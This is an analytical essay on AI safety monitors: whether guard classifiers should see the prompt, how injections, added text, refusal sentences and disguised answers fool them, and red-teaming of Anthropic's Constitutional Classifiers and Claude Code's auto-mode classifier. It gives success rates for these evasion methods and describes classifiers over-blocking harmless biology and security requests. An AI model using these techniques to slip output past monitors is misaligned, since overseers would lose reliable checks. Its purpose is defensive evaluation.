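Deployed monitors that can see the prompt also block many harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But most sessions have nothing to do with biology, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

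Hiding the prompt did not cause these false alarms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. It also reports that outside evaluators could not test Fable 5 fully because the model refused or rerouted some of their questions. Anthropic says the biology classifiers look for harmful outputs as well as restricted requests.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. The newly allowed requests include everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Better rules could fix these mistakes because the text of the questions already showed that they were harmless. But the 85% is a relative reduction. If the original classifier had flagged 90% of harmless biology questions, the new one would still flag about 14%.

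Professional researchers face a different problem, because even after the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also said a new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but it also reports that the classifiers still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. According to the card, the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so the separate classifiers are probably a bigger obstacle for specialists than the model's own refusals.

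In its description of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says that legitimate penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, differs from the harmful kind in who does the work and with what authorisation. It still planned to block requests for this work, even when users claimed authorisation in the prompt, until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

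OpenAI may run an extra automated check on a biology or cybersecurity request before returning the answer. It says that whether the user sees a notice about the check can depend on recent account activity as well as the request. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises blocked users to narrow the request and explain the outcome they want, but warns that new wording does not change what is allowed. When individual security specialists want wider access, OpenAI takes identity verification and hardware security keys into account.

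Both companies therefore rely on evidence that is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. For example, Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists gives approved users a version with looser biology safeguards. Because this kind of evidence is tied to the account, an operator could also use it with an output-only monitor, by setting a higher threshold for verified users without showing the monitor their prompts.

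## Attacks on monitors through the prompt and through the output

Account checks help honest specialists, but they don't stop a user from writing text to fool the monitor. Under the break-even rule, hiding the prompt is worthwhile when injections in the prompt succeed often (a high *q*) and injections that reach the monitor through the response succeed much less often (a low *q*₀). The earlier examples used invented values for both.

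The guarded model writes the hostile text into its response with probability *r*, and the text, once there, changes the monitor's verdict with probability *s*, so *q*₀ = *rs*. Researchers who study the output route usually edit the response themselves, which sets *r* to 1, so their results estimate only *s*.

### Injections in the prompt

Developers have warned about injection attacks on monitors more than they have measured them. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that injection might alter or bypass Llama Guard, but they gave no success rate. They hired outside contractors to red-team the model because they were concerned about what it might write if used as a chatbot, not about whether a prompt could change its verdicts.

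OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of two open-weight guard models, which label text according to a policy the operator supplies. OpenAI instructed the models to withhold a phrase or a password, then sent user messages that tried to extract it. The table compares how often each guard resisted with how often the general-purpose model it came from did.

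| What the model had to withhold | Larger model | Larger guard | Smaller model | Smaller guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase, unless the user met a secret condition | 78% | 73% | 64% | 51% |
| A phrase banned in the system message | 91% | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| A phrase banned in the developer's message | 91% | 79% | 66% | 44% |
| A password in the system message | 97% | 100% | 95% | 93% |
| A password in the developer's message | 100% | 99% | 95% | 92% |

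The guards protected passwords about as well as the original models, but users could more easily get them to produce a forbidden phrase. OpenAI does not know why. The result is worrying because a verdict of "safe" is also a short phrase that an attacker wants the model to produce. But OpenAI ran these tests with the guards acting as chatbots, a use it advises against, and the guards had nothing to classify. The smaller guard's 49% failure rate on the first test is therefore not an estimate of *q*. It is also not clear evidence for hiding the prompt, since words that manipulate a guard in a user's message might also work in a response.

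Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists robustness to prompt injection among its agent evaluations. That evaluation tests whether hostile text can hijack an agent, not whether it can change a monitor's verdict.

The effect of injection attacks on other classifiers varies widely. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that injected text moved between 15% and 54% of verdicts to the attacker's chosen label, depending on which of five news-topic classifiers was attacked. In one test from *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content under changing rules, an attack lowered the average F1 only from 0.60 to 0.58. In another, DeepSeek-V3.1 withstood direct injections but had a significant weakness against a different kind. An F1 of 0.60 without any attack is already poor, and *GMP* concludes that injection was not the main limit on the moderator's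 performance.

A user can also fool a monitor that reads prompts without writing anything addressed to the monitor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that detection fell to 24% on new harmful prompts that used a plausible professional setting as a cover story. Hiding the prompt removes both injections and cover stories, but it also removes whatever the request would have revealed. The paper also reports that accuracy could change by about 20 percentage points when only the operator's instructions to the guard changed, so some of this fragility occurs without an attacker.

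The 24% figure also comes from guards that judged prompts alone. A cover story may stop working once the guard can see the answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which a guard passes a prompt as safe but flags it when the response is included.

A guard model can be a strong defence against ordinary jailbreaks even if nobody has shown that it resists injection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model and 3% of the time when an 8-billion-parameter guard model protected it. Five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference. The attack search against each safeguard continued from the results of the undefended run, so the guard faced more than a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

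### Attacks that arrive in the response

The clearest evidence on attacks through the output comes from Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) in *Know Thy Judge*. They gave each of four open guard models 100 answers from a public jailbreak benchmark, half of them harmful, along with the plain request behind each answer. They then changed the answers without removing the harmful content.

In the first set of changes, another language model rewrote the answers as bullet points, as news or as a story. A person labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. In the second set, the researchers kept the wording and added either an instruction to the guard or harmless text. The table gives the miss rates.

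| Guard | Original answers | Told as a story | With an instruction to the guard | With harmless text added (worse of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% |

The instruction, which is what most people mean by an injection, hardly worked. It caused one extra miss in 50 for Llama Guard 3 and none for the other three guards. The harmless text did far more damage. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original answers, labelled every answer safe when the text was added. But the effect was inconsistent, and one version of the same change lowered ShieldGemma's miss rate from 50% to 28%.

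This pattern suggests that the guards failed because the surrounding text obscured the harmful part, not because they followed an instruction. General-purpose models may be different, since Eiras and colleagues report that the simple instruction did succeed against a recent 8-billion-parameter model built to judge all kinds of text. An operator who uses such a model as a monitor has more reason to hide the user's instructions from it than one who uses a dedicated guard.

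There were 50 harmful answers, so each one counts for two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise on stories is 12 answers, which is hard to attribute to chance, but WildGuard's rise is only five answers.

All four guards received the request, so the experiment cannot show whether an output-only monitor would have done better or worse. It does show that text in the response can defeat a guard even when the prompt contains nothing hostile, since the guards received the benchmark's plain statement of what the attacker wanted rather than a prompt written by an attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a research judge with similar inputs, which receives the harmful request and the response but never the attack prompt. This design would be attractive for a real monitor because it supplies context without exposing the monitor to the user's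 wording, but it works in research because the tester already knows what the attacker wants. AutoDefense's agents try to get the same benefit without that knowledge by inferring the prompt from the response.

Eiras and colleagues also edited the answers directly. They think a prompt could very probably make at least some models add such text to their own answers, but they note that nobody had studied this. It is more certain that a prompt could change an answer's style, since users ask for stories every day and models write them.

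*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) came closer to testing the whole path. Users supplied harmful text and asked a model to do a harmless task with it, much like the user with the leaflet. OpenAI's Moderation API and three versions of Llama Guard all kept the rate of harmful responses at or below 5.3%. When benign text surrounded the harmful text, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to 83%, 87% and 78% under the three versions of Llama Guard, but under the Moderation API the rate stayed below 5.3% for every model tested.

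GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may refuse more of these tasks. The Moderation API's success is also hard to interpret, because this paper's measure would probably count any translation of the hateful leaflet as harmful, whatever the user wanted it for. A filter that blocked every such translation would therefore look perfect.

### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Added text can also mislead a guard because of what the guard learned in training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* examined the training data for two families of guard models. WildGuard's training set contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of them (10,651) are refusals, and none of the refusals are labeled harmful. In the data for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled harmful.

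To test whether guards learn to associate refusals with safety, the researchers added a refusal sentence to each of 282 harmful responses, without changing anything else in the prompt or response. They counted how often at least one of three refusal sentences changed a correct verdict of "harmful" to "safe". As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal.

| Guard | Training data | Verdicts flipped by a refusal sentence | Verdicts flipped by a control sentence |
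|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The control shows that almost any added sentence had the effect seen in the fourth row. Without the control, the 5.6% there would look like a mild case of the same weakness. For WildGuard, the refusal itself was clearly responsible.

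These percentages are out of all 282 harmful responses, including those the guard had missed from the start. WildGuard originally caught only 67% of them, so the refusal sentences made it miss about 56% of those it had caught. That is the better estimate of *s*, at least for an attacker who gets three tries. On a second test set, with the sentence in a different position, the figure was about 70%.

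The guards trained on Aegis 2.0 probably did better because that dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that decline in many ways, such as by explaining the danger or suggesting something else. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data made the difference. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data, also had the weakness to varying degrees. Smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

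The added sentence often made these guards classify a response as safe without classifying it as a refusal, so they could apparently still detect that the model had complied. Some of the guards give a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal. When the added sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, it also flipped the refusal verdict in only 62% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 19%.

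This makes a repair possible. The researchers found the small share of each guard's internal components that carried the shortcut and switched them off. Across seven guards, the average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 on unaltered responses fell by only 0.3 points. The repair also worked on other test sets and when the sentence appeared elsewhere in the response. However, the researchers used the same three refusal sentences to find the components and to test the repair, so an attacker who used different wording might succeed more often.

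Hiding the prompt doesn't help against this shortcut, because the misleading sentence is in the response. It may make detection slightly worse, since a guard that reads the prompt has more evidence that the answer is harmful. A model can also produce the misleading sentence without an attacker, by half-heartedly declining a request and then fulfilling it.

### Monitors on unfamiliar text

Attacks on the guarded model can also unintentionally disrupt the monitor, because a jailbroken model may write in a way that the monitor's training data didn't include. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, which are guard models that researchers use to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, assessed responses from four models under five kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 of the responses.

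On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often barely better than guessing. On direct requests with no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of one model's responses and up to 58% of another's. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge, another of the four judges, the AUC on one model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

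These figures are a poor guide to how a monitor performs on ordinary traffic, because the researchers, to save labour, had people label only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That left out nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and all the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. The remaining responses were either truly harmful or wrongly flagged by StrongREJECT, and telling those two groups apart is much harder than a deployed monitor's usual task.

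People considered only 1,437 of the responses flagged by StrongREJECT harmful, a precision of 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts are clear.) One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps whatever the judge flags, so it accumulates false alarms that look like successes. A published attack success rate can therefore be far too high if no person checked it. Eiras and colleagues avoided this problem by using human labels.

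The paper also weakens the case for solving the problem with more monitors, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When all the other judges misjudged a response, one judge was right only 17% of the time. An operator who runs an output-only monitor alongside an exchange monitor, hoping each will catch what the other misses, should check whether their mistakes are independent.

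### A fixed filter for known secrets

In one experiment, a check on the output alone never failed. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access code, into the instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, sending ten prompts per round and adapting to the replies. The researchers compared nine configurations, including one with no defence.

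Every defence that relied on telling the model to keep the secrets eventually failed, the strongest after 277 rounds. The first to fail, after 39 rounds, screened the user's prompts with fixed patterns and a language-model classifier. That classifier is a prompt-only monitor, and the attacker got past it by finding requests that it did not classify as attacks.

The output filter was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any response containing a piece of the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter, alone or with all the other defences, though their description of the runs implies 30,000 attacks in total. When they removed the filter and kept the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a whole secret.

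The filter succeeded because this kind of harm is unusually simple. A response that contains the access code is a leak no matter who asked for it or why. In the formal model, the prompt adds no information about harm once the response is known, so hiding the prompt does not make the filter less accurate. The filter also compares strings rather than following instructions, so an injection cannot manipulate it. Neither condition holds for a guard model that has to judge a leaflet or an explanation of locks.

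The perfect score partly reflects how the researchers measured leaks. They searched for much the same strings that the filter blocked, so a response that got past the filter was almost certain to count as clean. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that neither the filter nor the scoring would detect a secret that the model encoded or reworded. Several of them also work for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind. The experiment is good evidence that users' arguments don't affect a string-matching filter, but it does not show that no secrets got out.

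### How much of the risk hiding the prompt removes

Suppose that a hostile passage has the same chance *s* of fooling a monitor wherever the monitor reads it. An injection then succeeds with probability *q* = *s* against a monitor that sees the prompt and *q*₀ = *rs* against one that doesn't. Hiding the prompt therefore lowers the success rate by the fraction 1 − *r*, the share of hostile passages that the guarded model doesn't reproduce. If the model reproduces one passage in five, hiding the prompt lowers the success rate by 80%. If an attacker can get the model to reproduce the passage by asking for a story, *r* is close to 1 and hiding the prompt barely lowers the success rate.

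If the risk from attacks through the prompt is small, removing most of it may not be worth the extra misses. The results from Eiras and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the risk can be for a dedicated guard. The added harmless text reversed all of WildGuard's catches and about 25% of Llama Guard 3's, while the direct instruction reversed at most 2% for any of the four guards. The table uses these values in the earlier example, where half of harmful exchanges carry an injection and a monitor that isn't under attack misses 10% of harmful exchanges with the prompt and 25% without it.

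| Chance that the text fools the monitor (*s*) | Misses per 100 harmful exchanges, prompt visible | Misses with the prompt hidden, *r* = 0 | Misses with the prompt hidden, *r* = 50% | Hiding the prompt reduces misses if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9 | 25 | 25.4 | never |
| 25% | 21.3 | 25 | 29.7 | never |
| 100% | 55 | 25 | 43.8 | *r* is below 80% |

An operator should hide the prompt from a guard as vulnerable to attack as WildGuard was in that test, unless the guarded model reproduces at least four in five hostile passages. If the guard is as resistant as Llama Guard 3, the operator should show it the prompt, even if the guarded model never reproduces any hostile passages. In this example, the choice of guard matters more than anything about the attack's route.

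The weak point in this calculation is that it assumes *s* is the same in both places. Harmless text might hide a harmful answer from the monitor when it surrounds the answer but have no effect in the prompt. An instruction to the monitor might be more or less convincing in a response than in a user's message. None of the experiments above compared verdicts on the same passage in the prompt and in the response, and none measured *r*. Human red-teaming of complete systems doesn't separate the two steps either, because an unsuccessful attack may have failed at the model or at the monitor.

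Researchers could measure both fairly easily. To measure *s*, they would place the same passages in the prompt, in the response and in neither, then compare an exchange monitor with an output-only monitor trained on the same data. To measure *r*, which doesn't require a monitor, they would ask the guarded model to include the passages in its answers and count how many appear intact.

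## Red-teaming of classifiers that judge output alone or with its prompt

Red-teaming a complete system measures how often determined people get harmful answers past both the model and the monitor, which is what an operator most wants to know. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues used red-teaming to compare a system that judged the prompt and the response separately with one that judged the response together with its prompt.

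Both systems use Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose training follows a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. To build the first ones, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training write requests and answers covering each rule. They varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, then trained the classifiers on the results, along with harmless text to reduce false alarms. In the 2026 comparison, the rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

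The older system was a version of Anthropic's 2025 pair of classifiers. Further testing had shown that it missed some outputs whose meaning depended on the prompt. The exchange classifier that replaced the pair first scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues built it without special training by running their input classifier past the end of the prompt and into the response.

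### How Anthropic scored the attacks

The red-teamers had eight target questions about these weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues say universality matters because a person without expertise would need detailed answers to many questions to build such a weapon, and could not easily tell which answers were wrong.

Language models graded the red-teamers' answers. For each question, a model without safeguards wrote reference answers, and other models turned these into a rubric listing the points a detailed answer would contain. A red-teamer's answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

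Anthropic paid up to $25,000 or $35,000 for an attack, depending on the campaign. The red-teamers reported their own hours. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else.

Rubrics can overstate how useful an answer is. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful red-teamers in the 2025 programme, which used ten questions, had mainly exploited the grading, for example with answers that collected points because of their length. This makes the absolute number of vulnerabilities less reliable, but it affects the comparison less because Anthropic graded both systems in much the same way.

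### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older system (18.7 per million) and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange system (8.8 per million). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half, and attributes this to the classifier's access to both sides of the conversation.

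The counts are too small to establish that there was any improvement. Suppose the two systems were equally easy to break. The exchange system received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there, and the expected number would be 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

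If the two systems had the same true rate, a gap at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as the observed one would appear about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the older system's rate to the exchange system's runs from 0.5 to 19. If the true ratio is about what Anthropic observed, a test would need about 1.7 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level (one-sided).

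Even this calculation may be generous, because it treats the vulnerabilities as independent. A red-teamer who finds one weakness can often produce variations on it, and if some of the 13 arose that way, they provide less evidence than 13 separate discoveries would.

The discovery times have the same weakness. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange system did this. It took 100 hours, but that figure is one person's estimate of the time spent on one attack. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the final system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first vulnerability for any of their systems. The other vulnerability in the exchange system must therefore have taken less than 30 hours.

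The figures for refusals are more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the first week of live use, the older system refused 0.073% of traffic and the exchange system refused 0.038%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference because a commercial service handles a lot of traffic in a week, but the systems guarded different models and may have received different kinds of requests.

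Refusals can also be reduced without context. Anthropic had already cut the increase in the refusal rate about fivefold, from 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 version, while its classifiers still read prompts and responses separately.

### Other differences between the systems

Anthropic's exchange classifier could see the prompt, but it was also a larger model than the older output classifier. Anthropic built it from Claude Haiku 3.5, which had also been the basis for the older input classifier. Sharma and colleagues had trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed false alarm rate. The larger model is also why the exchange system needed about 50% more computation. Testing the older system with a Haiku-sized output classifier would have shown how much of the improvement came from size.

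The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older system and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the classifiers largely determine how robust a system is. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 results support this view. When they replayed a sample of red-teamers' prompts, 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and also adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Still, a more capable model might refuse more attacks or give better answers to the ones that succeed, so the difference in models could favour either system.

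The older system also read the prompt, through its input classifier. The experiment therefore compares reading the prompt and output separately with reading them together, and does not test an output-only monitor by itself. Without the input classifier to stop some attacks first, the older output classifier would probably have let more through, so in this respect the comparison may understate what an operator loses by hiding the prompt from every monitor.

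The red-teaming results provide some evidence about prompt injection. In the older system, an attacker had to get past two classifiers, and an injection in the prompt could not directly reach the one that read the response. In the exchange system, a single successful injection could defeat the only classifier. Red-teamers had a financial reason to look for one, and Sharma and colleagues list prompt injection among the common techniques in their 2025 programme. If injections had worked easily against the exchange classifier, it should have failed more often than the older pair, but its observed failure rate was lower. With only two vulnerabilities, this comparison rules out a very large weakness to injection but not a moderate one.

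One result from 2025 favours hiding the prompt. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on attacks built with techniques absent from the training data, and the output classifier did better on these than on familiar attacks. They suggest two reasons. A new kind of prompt is unfamiliar to a classifier that reads prompts, but the resulting answer may look much like other harmful answers. The new attacks also tended to make the model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. An exchange classifier sees the unfamiliar prompt as well as the answer.

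### Two-stage screening and the final system

Anthropic next tried to make exchange classifiers cheaper to run. In its two-stage system, as in Claude Code's monitor, a small classifier reads every exchange and a larger one rechecks those it flags. The first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so it accounts for about 77% of the total cost, even though the second stage makes the final decision.

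The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the guarded model reads and writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score slightly more weight.

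| System | How it reads prompt and response | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computation (older system = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | Separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Together | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
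| Final system | Together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is very little data. By the same calculation as before, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time if the final system were no harder to break than the older pair, and about 55% of the time if it were no harder to break than the first exchange classifier. The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which Anthropic ran it on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% of 2025. The drop is about 32% relative to the older system's 0.073% in the table, and the first exchange classifier's rate was lower still.

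The three systems that read prompt and response together had a total of 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If the rates were equal, the chance of a gap this favourable to the newer systems would be about 4.5%. This is better evidence that the newer systems are harder to break, but worse evidence about the effect of reading the prompt, because much else had also changed. The later systems used newer base models, and the bounty programme had replaced four of the eight questions, given red-teamers sample questions with their rubrics and shifted its rewards towards universal attacks. The programme's changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, in which case the later systems are better than their rates suggest.

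Another experiment shows directly that some of the gains did not come from seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe and two external classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. All three read both the prompt and the response, and all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. The probe almost matched the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the two combined let through clearly fewer attacks than either alone. Since both saw the same text, this improvement came from using a different kind of monitor. Combining them probably helped because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the external classifiers' mistakes than theirs did with each other's. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best weighting for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it.

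The bounty results also do not set an upper limit on what attackers can do. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert red-teamers outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

### What disguise costs the attacker

An attacker who makes the model disguise its answer may get a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly normally, 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

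Losing even some detail matters when the attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. Each step then succeeds 77% of the time on average, and the chance of completing a ten-step process falls from about 60% with full detail throughout to 7%. They acknowledge that the model probably exaggerates the protection, because a real attacker can notice a failed step and ask again.

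The break-even rule counts every miss equally, but a miss that gives the attacker a garbled answer does less harm than one that gives a clear answer. Hiding the prompt therefore does somewhat less harm than the number of misses suggests. How much less is uncertain, because neither disguise tested relied on the prompt for its meaning. Disguises that do rely on it, which an output-only monitor therefore cannot detect however well it is trained, could reduce the quality of the attacker's answers by more or less than these two did. The large difference between the two measured losses in quality also suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce it less, as Cunningham and colleagues warn.

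### Government testers and newer classifiers

Government testers had much more access than the bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several versions of the classifiers, including some that guarded Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers had internal documentation, unguarded versions of the models and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

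Red-teamers found that some injections could get past early classifiers completely. This is the clearest evidence that *q*, the success rate of injections in the break-even rule, can be high for a monitor built for real use. But Anthropic does not report how often the injections worked or whether they reached the classifiers through the prompt or the response. Anthropic says it has fixed these weaknesses.

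The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers did not detect. Anthropic responded by restructuring the whole system instead of blocking that one attack. Its account does not describe the new structure but is consistent with the move to exchange classifiers. If that was the change, Anthropic had evidence of the dangers of both injections and disguised outputs, and chose to show its monitor more of the conversation.

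Anthropic has since extended the approach to other subjects. According to its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, all its recent frontier models have classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and Fable 5 adds new ones for areas such as cybersecurity. The card also reports that an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

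Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic says the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, and that a retrained classifier now blocks the bypass more than 99% of the time. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extremely strong.

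The incident led Anthropic to propose a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Its factors include how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, and how easy it is to find and use. A disguise that ruins the model's answers would therefore score lower than one that leaves them intact, whereas the count of high-risk vulnerabilities gives every attack above the threshold equal weight. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level, "critical", which does not rule out less severe ones.

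None of these later tests compared a classifier that was given the prompt with one that wasn't, so they are evidence about the strength of Anthropic's safeguards as a whole. They do show that the company has moved toward giving its classifiers more context, and its newest monitor gets even more. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude judges its own conversation after each response. On Claude Fable 5, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both overlooked do not count as misses.

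A 1% false alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking but may be acceptable for deciding which conversations to examine further. Self-assessment also gives up the protection that hiding the prompt was meant to provide, because any user text that misled Claude during the conversation is still in its context when it makes the assessment.

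## Monitors that see only part of the context

Most agent monitors see more than an output-only monitor, which reads nothing the user wrote, but less than Claude's self-assessment, which reads the whole conversation, because their designers can choose which parts of the context to show them. The best-documented example is auto mode, the setting that turns on Claude Code's classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode in current versions, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

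### Choosing text by its author

The reason for each choice about what the classifier reads becomes clear if one asks who could have written the text.

| Text | Who could have written it | Does the classifier read it? |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | The user | Yes |
| Agent's commands | The agent, possibly after an attacker has hijacked it | Yes |
| Agent's explanations | The same agent | No |
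| Tool results | The author of any file or web page the agent opens | No |
| Auto mode rules in the user's own settings | The user | Yes |
| Auto mode rules stored in the project | Anyone who can change the project's files | No |

In this setting the classifier protects the user, so the user's messages are the best evidence of what the agent is allowed to do. Tool results can carry hostile text and the agent's explanations can contain excuses, so Anthropic hides both from the classifier. The classifier has to read the agent's commands because it judges them, but Claude Code removes the descriptions the agent attaches and passes on only the part that will run.

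Hiding tool results from a classifier often weakens it only slightly. Suppose an agent reads a planted file with instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and follows them. The classifier doesn't see the file, but it can detect that the command sends passwords somewhere the user never mentioned. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 27 of its 28 rules for coding agents on the proposed action alone. The remaining rule, against acting on planted instructions, needed context from the project.

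The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. Users can write rules telling the classifier which destinations to trust and which actions to allow. The classifier ignores any such rules in the project's settings files, because a project downloaded from a stranger could otherwise include rules that allow whatever actions its author wants. It still reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent also loads. That file is often part of the project too, so the user may not have written it.

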